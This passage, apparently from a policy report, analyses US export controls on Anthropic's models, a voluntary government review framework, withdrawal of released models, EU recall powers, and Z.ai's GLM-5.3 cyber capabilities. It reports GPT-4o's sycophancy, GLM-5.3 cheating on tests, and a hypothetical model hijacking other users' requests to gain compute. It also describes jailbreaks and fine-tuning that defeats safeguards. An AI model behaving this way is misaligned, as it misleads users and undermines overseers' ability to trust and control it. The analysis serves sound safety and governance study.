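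Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide from 1 July. According to Sobhan (2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

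Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer (2026) sees as a response to the order. With that data, the company might be able to cut off only foreign users if the controls were reimposed, but customers would have to prove their nationality to use its chatbot.

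### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both powers fit the order awkwardly. The military-intelligence power concerns particular countries, but the order applied to every foreign person, including civilians from Canada and Britain. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Rep. Liccardo and three other members of Congress, from both parties, asked in a letter whether Commerce had followed the public-notice and interagency process that the Act requires for controls on emerging technologies (Rep.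 Liccardo's office, 2026).

According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He explained that an "is informed" letter, unlike a licence application, does not need sign-off from other departments. His explanation concerns such letters in general and does not establish whether Commerce could treat the models as an emerging technology without following the process in the Act.

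The most doubtful step was treating remote use of a model as an export. A user who prompts Fable receives an answer, but not the weights or code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software on someone else's servers is not an export if it involves no transfer of technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS did not yet have this power.

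The government's best reply is that remote access can pass on much of what the weights contain because it makes distillation possible. Anthropic itself accuses Chinese developers of distillation. But Harvard Law Review compares the problem with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can laboriously recover the source code from object code, yet under the rules, giving object code to a foreign person inside the United States is expressly not a deemed export. It is hard to see why distillation, which produces only an imitation, should count when sharing object code doesn't.

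Commerce might have had a stronger legal case for controlling the model's answers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that some outputs could themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they gave the information needed to build a cyberweapon that the rules already cover. But such a control would apply only to those outputs, and it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop them. Rozenshtein also considers a control on the weights alone. It would have fitted the law best and left ordinary users unaffected, but it could have shut out some of the foreign researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

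Legion LegalTech, a US company with staff in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the immediate harm to Legion and much of the reason for a court to rule. Public reports gave no outcome for the case by early December, so whether Commerce has the power to issue such an order remains an open question for other developers.

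### Why the government acted

Officials said the order was issued for security reasons. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks.

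The evidence from the Amazon report was weak. When Anthropic tested other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the security experts who signed the open letter also thought the government was overstating the threat.

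Others suspected that the order stemmed from a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. One commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials and saw the order as another attempt to hurt a company they disliked. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's designation, though neither ruling concerned the export order. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), while a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon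 (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

The Council on Foreign Relations mentions another theory, that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to a powerful version of the model without the White House's permission.

Two weeks after the order, officials also asked OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute with them, to limit a new model. That makes it less likely that the order against Anthropic came purely from a grudge. The feud could still explain why Anthropic got a binding order with so little time to comply. So could an earlier request to withdraw Fable, also reported by Politico, which Anthropic apparently turned down. A real fear about security and a hostile relationship could easily have reinforced each other.

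### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI had planned an open launch. At the government's request, it instead began with a limited preview for trusted partners, whose names it had shared with officials, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 partners and that Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's own tests had placed the model below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

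OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary but said it should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. OpenAI accepted the delay as the fastest way to a general release. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

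The request came before the government had finished designing its process for such cases. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary framework. It works as follows:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
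2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days in the order come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait much longer. News reports often describe the 30 days as the time before public release instead.

The order says that this part of it does not authorise a mandatory licence or advance approval for new models. Ten days later, Commerce required a licence for Fable. When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's pathway. Kessler can send the letters, so a developer that hears this from him has good reason to treat the framework as compulsory.

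The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice, and so did the Center for American Progress, a think tank with different politics. The Center reports that officials finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The secrecy makes the system hard to defend, even for people who want the government to check dangerous models. Developers need to know how long a review can last, what would lead to a refusal and how to appeal, and publishing those rules would not help an attacker. The tests themselves may need to be classified, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train for them.

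Early access might not have prevented the June shutdown. The government had seen Fable before its release, and the Amazon report reached officials within three days of the launch. Anthropic has since promised to give the government earlier access to both the model and its safeguards, so that officials can try to break the safeguards in advance. They will still miss some jailbreaks, so a workable system needs a rule for what happens when somebody finds one later.

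Anthropic proposed part of such a rule with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points: how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would have scored low on at least the first point. Anthropic also wants Congress to give the government a clear legal power to block unsafe releases, much as the EU's AI Act already allows regulators to order a recall.

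### Restricting the models that can be restricted

Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi series, was one of the models that matched Fable in Anthropic's tests. For 18 days, a security team in Paris could not use Fable but could use a Chinese model to find the same flaws that had led to the ban. On 27 July, less than four weeks after the controls ended, Moonshot published the weights of the much stronger Kimi K3. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick had asked whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained in unrestricted public use.

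This is a strong objection to the June order, because the order responded to a report of abilities that other models already offered. It is a weaker objection to controls on Mythos-class models in general. The first open-weight model to perform about as well as Mythos 5 in the UK institute's tests was Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. If somebody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable in June, switching the model off could have kept abilities at that level from many attackers for about five months.

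The order also did harm that continued after access returned. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. A business abroad that depends on a hosted US model now has to plan for losing it without notice, a risk it can avoid by running a model's weights on its own machines. Demand was already moving toward open-weight models. According to a commentary in Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who switch models easily, so the figure overstates the Chinese share of AI use as a whole. Most of the growth must also have had other causes, such as price.

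US export law has little power over a model that a Chinese company trained and published in China. It also restricts US developers that host their models more than those that have already published the weights, because published material falls outside the rules. This could reward developers for choosing the less reversible kind of release. But weights are not published until the developer uploads them, and Commerce could try to require a licence by letter before then. A US developer that planned to ignore the voluntary framework would have to expect such a letter. The developer could argue that the First Amendment protects publication, but it would probably have to hold back the weights while a court decided.

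## Withdrawal: what can be undone when a danger appears after release

A host can withdraw a model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. This difference matters partly because tests before release miss some dangers, which come to light only months later even though the weights have not changed.

### How an unchanged model becomes dangerous

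*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes two ways a danger can appear after release. Testers may miss it beforehand, or people may later find ways to get more capability out of the model.

A better prompt can be enough to recover hazardous knowledge that a safeguard seemed to have removed. Qi and colleagues did this with an early model protected by TAR by questioning it in its usual chat format. A developer that had run only the standard test would have missed the remaining knowledge.

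Agent software, which lets a model run commands and work through long tasks, can also improve after release. Better software might have prevented some of gpt-oss's failures at hacking puzzles, such as wasting time on slow commands, without any change to the model's weights. OpenAI did not measure how many failures it would have prevented.

Even a higher rate limit can make a released model more dangerous. O'Brien, Ee and Williams imagine a company that lets customers send more prompts per hour. Agent programs that used to stall after a few minutes start to work, and people use them to destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets about computer chips.

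More computing at run time allows more attempts, and falling prices make them affordable. If a model completes an attack in 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can afford 45 attempts instead of one raises the chance of at least one success from 2% to about 60%. The prices of Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro differed by a factor of about 45.

Further training starts from the file the developer released and changes the weights of one user's copy. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. Developers also train their own models further to make them more capable, as Z.ai did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and anyone with open weights and enough money can do the same.

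Sometimes a danger appears after release only because people have learned more about the model, not because the model has changed. The Amazon report on Fable 5 prompted tests that found the same minor ability in much weaker models. A more serious ability could go unnoticed in the same way.

A safety assessment can therefore go out of date. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, asks them to leave a safety margin for improvements made after the assessment and to state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for release would no longer hold. Open-weight developers should take particular care in stating these conditions, because they cannot withdraw a model once it is released. If their case for release depends on nobody writing better agent software, it will probably fail within a year or two.

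### Correcting a hosted model

O'Brien, Ee and Williams use the term "deployment corrections" for what a host can do about a danger it finds after release. They adapted the process from the way security teams handle computer intrusions, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Detect the problem. The host repeats its safety tests on the released model, watches how people use it, and collects reports from users, researchers and journalists.
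2. Decide how serious it is. Staff rule out false alarms and approved tests, then pass real cases to someone with the authority to act.
3. Restrict the users or features involved, to contain the harm while the host looks for the cause.
4. Roll back to an earlier version if restrictions are not enough.
5. Shut the model down if there is no safe version to return to, or if nobody understands the cause.
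6. Restore service once the host has fixed the fault and outside testers have checked the repair.

When a danger develops quickly, the host may have to shut the model down before investigating. When it develops more slowly, the host has several narrower options, which it can combine.

| What the host restricts | How | Where it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Bans certain accounts, or keeps access only for an approved list | A known group is misusing the model |
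| Volume | Caps the number of prompts, users or applications | The harm depends on speed or scale, as with mass disinformation |
| Abilities | Filters answers, switches off fine-tuning, or limits how much text the model can consider at once | Software can recognise the dangerous output, such as a viral genome |
| Uses | Bans high-stakes applications, or cuts the model off from the web and other tools | The model is safe for conversation but not for acting by itself |

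Containing the harm and repairing the model are separate tasks. If a user has already obtained and circulated the design of a dangerous pathogen, banning the account achieves little, but the host still has to stop the model from giving the design to anyone else.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams would set an extremely high bar for restoring a model that had shown it could cause a catastrophe. If no repair is reliable, they say, the host should retire the model. It should also alert other developers, because their models may have the same fault. The paper uses invented incidents, so it describes how corrections could work but gives no evidence of how well they do. It also applies only to models whose developer controls access. For open-weight models, O'Brien, Ee and Williams consider the restrictions "largely unenforceable".

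### What must be ready before launch

A host that starts planning only after a danger appears may act too late. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. A developer therefore needs some automatic triggers, such as a limit on the share of answers that users mark as bad. Other triggers should lead to an emergency meeting, such as evidence that somebody has used the model to design a new pathogen. If the triggers are too sensitive, staff will get so many false alarms that they start to ignore the alarms.

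The developer also has to decide who can shut a model down. In one of the paper's scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning to get more computing power for its own task. By five, the security team has worked out that somebody or something has hacked the system. The team's leader shuts the model down without waking the chief executive, because the response plan allows it. Toyota similarly let any factory worker stop the production line by pulling a cord.

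O'Brien, Ee and Williams don't recommend a particular division of authority for AI companies. There is a good argument for including people who are not responsible for sales in the decision to shut down a model. A shutdown is certain to cost the company money immediately, while the danger may still be uncertain, so a manager with a revenue target will be tempted to wait for more evidence.

Customers who depend on the model need a fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. But the earlier model may share the fault. In the hijacking scenario, the company keeps its older models offline too until it has tested them. For some uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, no fallback is good enough, and it would be safer not to rely on the model at all.

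The developer should know which customers run safety-critical services, so that it can warn them first. It also needs contracts that let it restrict the model without notice and that exempt such restrictions from any promise of uninterrupted service. Otherwise it might owe customers compensation for every day it kept a dangerous model offline. A cloud company or other partner that holds a copy of the weights has to agree to the same plan, or the model could stay available through that partner.

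Withdrawal becomes harder as more people rely on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. Few businesses could have built anything on either by then. A model that has run customer service and hospital software for a year is much harder to switch off, and doing so may send customers to a competitor that has taken fewer precautions.

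### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 followed much of this process. The company described the withdrawal in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's tests before launch had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had little evidence to weigh against the good results. It released the new version and later called that the wrong decision. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

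OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back before paying customers, according to a post by Altman in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

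The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI took roughly one day to replace the model for a service with some 500 million users. It has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a launch if the model behaved badly, even when the measurements look good.

This was a fairly easy case, though, because OpenAI had a working earlier version and the fault was obvious to ordinary users, who had no reason to hide it. A criminal who found a way to get attack code out of the model would have kept it secret, so the company might have taken months to notice. The rollback also came too late for anyone who had already acted on the model's bad advice.

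### WizardLM-2 and its copies

A year earlier, Microsoft had tried to withdraw a model after publishing its weights. On 15 April 2024 a team of its researchers released WizardLM-2, whose largest published version was a fine-tuned copy of Mistral AI's open-weight Mixtral-8x22B. Every model needed approval from Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The team had missed a required test for toxic output, and Microsoft removed the weights within hours.

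The WizardLM team apologised, explaining that it had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new process. It promised to finish the test quickly and release the model again.

404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that by then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. Commercial hosts had copies too. OctoAI wrote in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* that Microsoft had withdrawn the model almost as fast as OctoAI could launch it. OctoAI kept it online and ran its own toxicity tests. Another host, DeepInfra, lists the smaller version for customers. The team had chosen the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants irrevocable copyright permission, so Microsoft had little legal basis for demanding the copies back.

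Microsoft removed the model because a test was missing, and nobody had found it to be dangerous, so the case is evidence of how copies spread but not of how much harm they do. Conditions for a recall were about as favorable as they could be, because Microsoft was rich and acted the same day, yet it still failed to get the model back.

The removal also made it harder for people to know what they were running. Ten days after the release, a GitHub user published *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (2024), which listed places to find copies and warned that these might not match the originals. Someone could have hidden a harmful change in one of them. A developer that takes weights down should leave its documentation and warnings online, along with the files' checksums (short codes that let people confirm a copy is genuine).

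### What remains possible for open weights

Tse and colleagues advise that if an open-weight model proves unacceptably dangerous after release, platforms, hosts and others who handle the model will have to deal with the danger. Platforms can take down copies, but they would have to keep searching, because people will upload the model again.

Cloud companies may have more control over the largest models, which few people can run on their own machines. O'Brien, Ee and Williams suggest that these companies check the identity of customers who rent unusual amounts of computing power, such as new users who want more than 1,000 chips for three months. The police could then ask a cloud company to trace a harmful model to the customer running it and shut it down. This would not stop a state with its own data centre or a hobbyist with a small model, and the cloud company may not know which model a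 customer is running.

A warning helps users and likely victims prepare, but attackers can also learn from it what to try. Software companies handle this problem by telling affected firms about a flaw privately, then publishing it once those firms have had time to fix it. An AI developer could do the same, though it would often have to warn competitors that use the same methods.

The developer can also publish a corrected successor. This matters most when many applications share one open model, because a single flaw can make them all fail together, as Tse and colleagues note. Most businesses will install a security fix, but someone using the model to write malware will keep the old version. A successor that is also faster or more capable would at least give everyone else a reason to switch.

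Defences in the wider world work against every copy of the model, whoever holds it. If the danger is cyberattack, people can patch the software the model can break into. If it is biological, companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers order. These defences are the only measures here that a determined attacker cannot avoid by keeping an old copy of the model, but they can take years to build.

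### The European power to request a recall

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to meet its legal duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before asking a provider to reduce a risk, the Commission must have a "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation under Article 92, which lets it test the model or appoint experts to do so. Article 93 sets no such condition for a recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate".

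In practice, a recall would probably come late in the process. The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice", and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists recall as a step for serious cases. If a provider offers its own measures to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

This power is stronger than the word "request" suggests. It is backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* He also doubts that the Commission's AI Office has enough staff to use its powers well. In August the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about cyber incidents involving their models, according to The Next Web.

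It is unclear what a recall of downloaded weights would involve. Article 3 of the Act defines recall only for an AI system, such as a finished chatbot, not for the model inside it. Recalling a system means taking any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, or aiming to take it out of service or disable it. Withdrawing a system means trying to stop it from reaching the market when it is already in the supply chain.

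If regulators applied the same definitions to models, the provider of a hosted model could comply by switching it off in the EU. An open-weight developer could take down its official files, ask platforms and hosts to do the same, and tell the business customers it knows about to stop using the model, but it could not disable copies on other people's computers. The word "aiming" suggests that a serious attempt might satisfy the law, in which case the developer would not have to do the impossible, but those copies would remain in use.

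The Code of Practice mentions changing a model's licence as one way to restrict it. That would not have helped with WizardLM-2, because people who already had the model could have kept using it under the old terms.

The Commission could achieve much more by acting while a developer is still hosting a model and has not yet published its weights. The Code already lists initially withholding the weights as an example of a safety measure. But Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights only eleven days after the model's hosted release, which would give regulators very little time to evaluate a model and negotiate with its developer.

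### What the ability to withdraw is worth

An example shows when keeping the power to withdraw a model is worth losing some of the benefits of open weights. Suppose a model will be useful for two years. Open release yields benefits of 10 a year, and hosting yields 7 because fewer people can use and adapt the model. These figures count everyone's gains, including the developer's.

With probability p, a serious danger appears after the first year. If the weights are public, it costs 100. If the model is hosted, the developer withdraws it at a cost of 5 and loses the second year's benefit of 7. The expected values are:

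open release = 10 + 10 − 100p = 20 − 100p

hosting = 7 + 7(1 − p) − 5p = 14 − 12p

Hosting is better when

14 − 12p > 20 − 100p

88p > 6

p > 6/88, or about 6.8%

A host that could not withdraw its model would expect a net benefit of 14 − 100p, where p is the chance of a danger, so the ability to withdraw is worth 88p. If p is 10%, that is 8.8, more than the 6 in benefits that a developer gives up over two years by hosting.

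Withdrawal is worth less if people can get the same abilities elsewhere. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an equivalent model is public anyway when the danger appears. The hosted model's withdrawal then prevents the damage only half the time, so an expected cost of 50p remains:

hosting = 14 − 12p − 50p = 14 − 62p

14 − 62p > 20 − 100p

38p > 6

p > 6/38, or about 15.8%

The threshold rises steeply from there. Once the chance of an equivalent public model passes 82%, open release is the better choice even if the danger is certain to appear. But a developer can't just assume the chance is that high, for the reasons that apply to any argument based on what rivals will do.

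Other assumptions matter as much. The table shows how likely the danger has to be before keeping control is better than immediate open release.

| Assumption | No equivalent model | 50% chance of an equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 6.8% | 15.8% |
| The danger costs 1,000 instead of 100 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| A fifth of the damage happens before the host reacts | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| The developer hosts for a year, then publishes if no danger has appeared | 3.5% | 8.6% |

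The size of the possible harm affects the decision most. If the harm is set at 1,000, a danger with a probability of just over 1% justifies hosting, even when there is a 50% chance that an equivalent model is public. Few developers could estimate such a small probability confidently, so the decision would depend heavily on how bad they think the worst case is.

Hosting for a year and then publishing does well because it gives up only 3 in benefits. Its expected value is 7 + 10(1 − p) − 5p, or 17 − 15p. But this assumes that any danger would become known during the hosted year, and hosting reveals little about what people could do by removing the safeguards or training the model further. The developer would have to spend the year looking for such dangers itself, or let outside teams modify the model on the developer's servers.

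## Weighing the answers: the release of GLM-5.3

A developer's answers to the seven questions will rarely all favour the same release route. A model might be dangerous in skilled hands, for example, but add little to what people can already download. It makes more sense to start with worst-case capability than to average the answers, because strong sales and a generous licence do not offset a serious danger. If worst-case capability is low, the developer can publish the weights without worrying much about people removing the model's refusals. If it is high, the decision depends on what would still prevent misuse after release, how much a delay would achieve, and how bad a mistake would be.

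### Two written rules

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It has three stages:

1. Anticipate. Staff write down what they expect the model to do and how they plan to release it, with options from internal use to open release. They choose comparable models as a "reference class" and hold workshops on how somebody could cause a catastrophe.
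2. Evaluate and mitigate. Staff test the model, usually before adding safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then rate its risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower. The rating determines which protections Meta needs before it can consider deployment.
3. Decide. Staff estimate the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. One of the same two executives then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards.

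Meta's central test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, and it has no fixed set of evaluations for deciding this, so the two executives have a lot of discretion. Meta promises to publish a report explaining each release, and to update the report if a closed model later becomes open. Outsiders can then check the reasoning, but if the report comes out with the weights, they can't do so in time to prevent a mistake.

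Tse and colleagues wrote their framework specifically for open-weight models. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones based on four dimensions. The deployment environment is where the model runs and under what oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm. Enabling capability is what the model can do without added safeguards, and societal resilience is how well society can withstand and recover from the harm. A model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed society's resilience. Publishing the weights can therefore push an unchanged model over a threshold, because more people can then use it without oversight.

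| | Meta | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | The developer, with no particular official named |
| Condition for release | Safeguards are in place, and the executives accept the remaining risk | For full open weights, the risk is broadly acceptable even from versions that others have modified |
| A borderline model | More tests or more safeguards | Staged or gated release, or hosting while the evaluation continues |
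| Left to judgement | What counts as a substantial contribution, and which safeguards are adequate | How to combine the four dimensions, and how much risk society can absorb |

Meta's rule is better on accountability because it names the people responsible. But the green-zone condition is a better test for open weights because it covers uncensored and maliciously trained versions, which an attacker would use. Neither rule produces an answer by calculation. The four dimensions have no units, and Tse and colleagues accept that different people will reach different conclusions about the same model.

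The framework cites Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. The framework came out in November 2026, more than two months after Z.ai published the model's weights, so it could not have guided the decision to release them. It is still a fair standard for judging that decision, because three of its eight contributors work for Z.ai.

### What Z.ai did

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai wanted the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards.

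Z.ai announced the release of the weights on the evening of 28 August, according to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, gives the date as 25 August. Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3* shows that Z.ai created the model's page that day. Developers can set up a page before announcing a release, which probably explains the difference.

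Accounts also differ on who could use the model first. Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners evaluated it in controlled settings, that broader access followed, and that the weights came last. But 杨 (2026) reported on launch day, in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*, that every subscriber to Z.ai's coding plan could already use it and that several other coding tools were offering early access. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* helps reconcile these accounts by reporting that Z.ai limited only its most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users. The security partners may also have started before the launch. Either way, trusted defenders were not the only ones with access to the model in the two weeks after 14 August.

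### How capable it was

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, compares the new model with GLM-5.2 and with closed models from other companies. The table shows its three cybersecurity tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitGym (869 exploitation tasks, six-hour limit) | 39 solved | 130 solved | 293 solved |
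| ExploitBench (progress towards a working attack) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.3 improved modestly at finding flaws and much more at exploiting them. Z.ai presented the model mainly as a tool for defence and said it matched Claude Mythos 5 at reviewing code and finding flaws. But the model improved most in the abilities that are most useful for attack, because attackers always need a working exploit, while defenders only sometimes need one to prove that a flaw is serious. GLM-5.3 was still well behind the best closed models at exploiting flaws.

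ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, and Z.ai combined the results from three versions of each task, so a score of 54.4 doesn't mean that the model completed attacks on 54% of the flaws. On ExploitGym, Z.ai adjusted the time limit for each model's speed, so the six-hour limit doesn't refer to actual elapsed time. As noze points out, Z.ai's list of the models it tested itself on ExploitGym doesn't include the closed ones.

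Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. In the model card, Z.ai calls the cyber ability "emergent", which could suggest a side effect of training the model to write better code, and says it developed faster than expected. Z.ai was trying to produce the ability, though it may well have been surprised by how fast the ability grew.

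The card gives no results for biology, and it reports no tests of a version trained for misuse, such as the one OpenAI made of gpt-oss. Its scores therefore describe what the unmodified model could do. Under the standard that Tse and colleagues set for open weights, Z.ai also needed to estimate what a well-resourced actor could modify the model to do.

### What outsiders found

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its assessment on 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights came out. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. On 29 September, Anthropic's researchers published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that the model could build complete cyberattacks without human help. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April. *Anthropic Finds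 GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the gap between the two models as small.

GLM-5.3-Flash is a smaller version of the model, with 321 billion parameters instead of 753 billion. In Anthropic's tests, it built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to a September report by the French news site Le Fil IA (2026).

Irregular, the security firm that had also tested GPT-6 Astra, reported less consistent results in October. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 3 of 13 attack scenarios. In separate tests it broke its instructions, and the headline of Pogorelec (2026), *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes the result as cheating. This calls for caution about every score here, since cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is. To prevent cheating in its own tests, Z.ai had restricted internet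 access and removed some information. Even success in 3 of 13 scenarios would matter to an attacker who can run the model repeatedly.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has accused it of covertly training on Claude's answers, so it has reasons to make GLM-5.3 look dangerous. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI. But their findings on capability agree with Z.ai's own scores, even though Z.ai had an interest in making its model look less alarming. Anthropic's findings on safeguards have less independent support, but anyone who doubts them can download the weights and repeat the tests.

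### Room for growth in published weights

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. A base model is the product of the first and usually most expensive stage of training, and developers improve it through further training. According to the model card, all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from that further training.

The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since 16 June, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI rated the model's cyber ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. For the 59 days before GLM-5.3 appeared, anyone could download a model whose base was capable of much more, and an evaluation of GLM-5.2 as released would not have revealed that capability.

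Outsiders might not have been able to make the same improvement. 杨 reports that Z.ai used dozens of times as many environments for long tasks as before, with more variety among them, and that the training run was very long. Z.ai also had its own training software and the staff who had built GLM-5.2. Further training doesn't always help this much. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking achieved very little, although its training set was small.

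A state or a rival developer might have comparable resources, so it might have been able to do the same. Public evidence doesn't show how much of the gain an outside team could have achieved, or at what cost. The case does show that published weights can leave a lot of room for improvement, and that even the developer may not know how much. Z.ai thinks it may still be far from the limit of this base model, in which case the GLM-5.3 weights that people now hold could also be improved much further.

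Developers that plan to keep training a base model after publishing a model built on it could therefore wait for the results of the next training run before publishing the current weights. If they don't wait, they could at least include an early version of that training in their worst-case tests. Z.ai was much better placed than any outside evaluator to do either with GLM-5.2.

### What still prevented misuse

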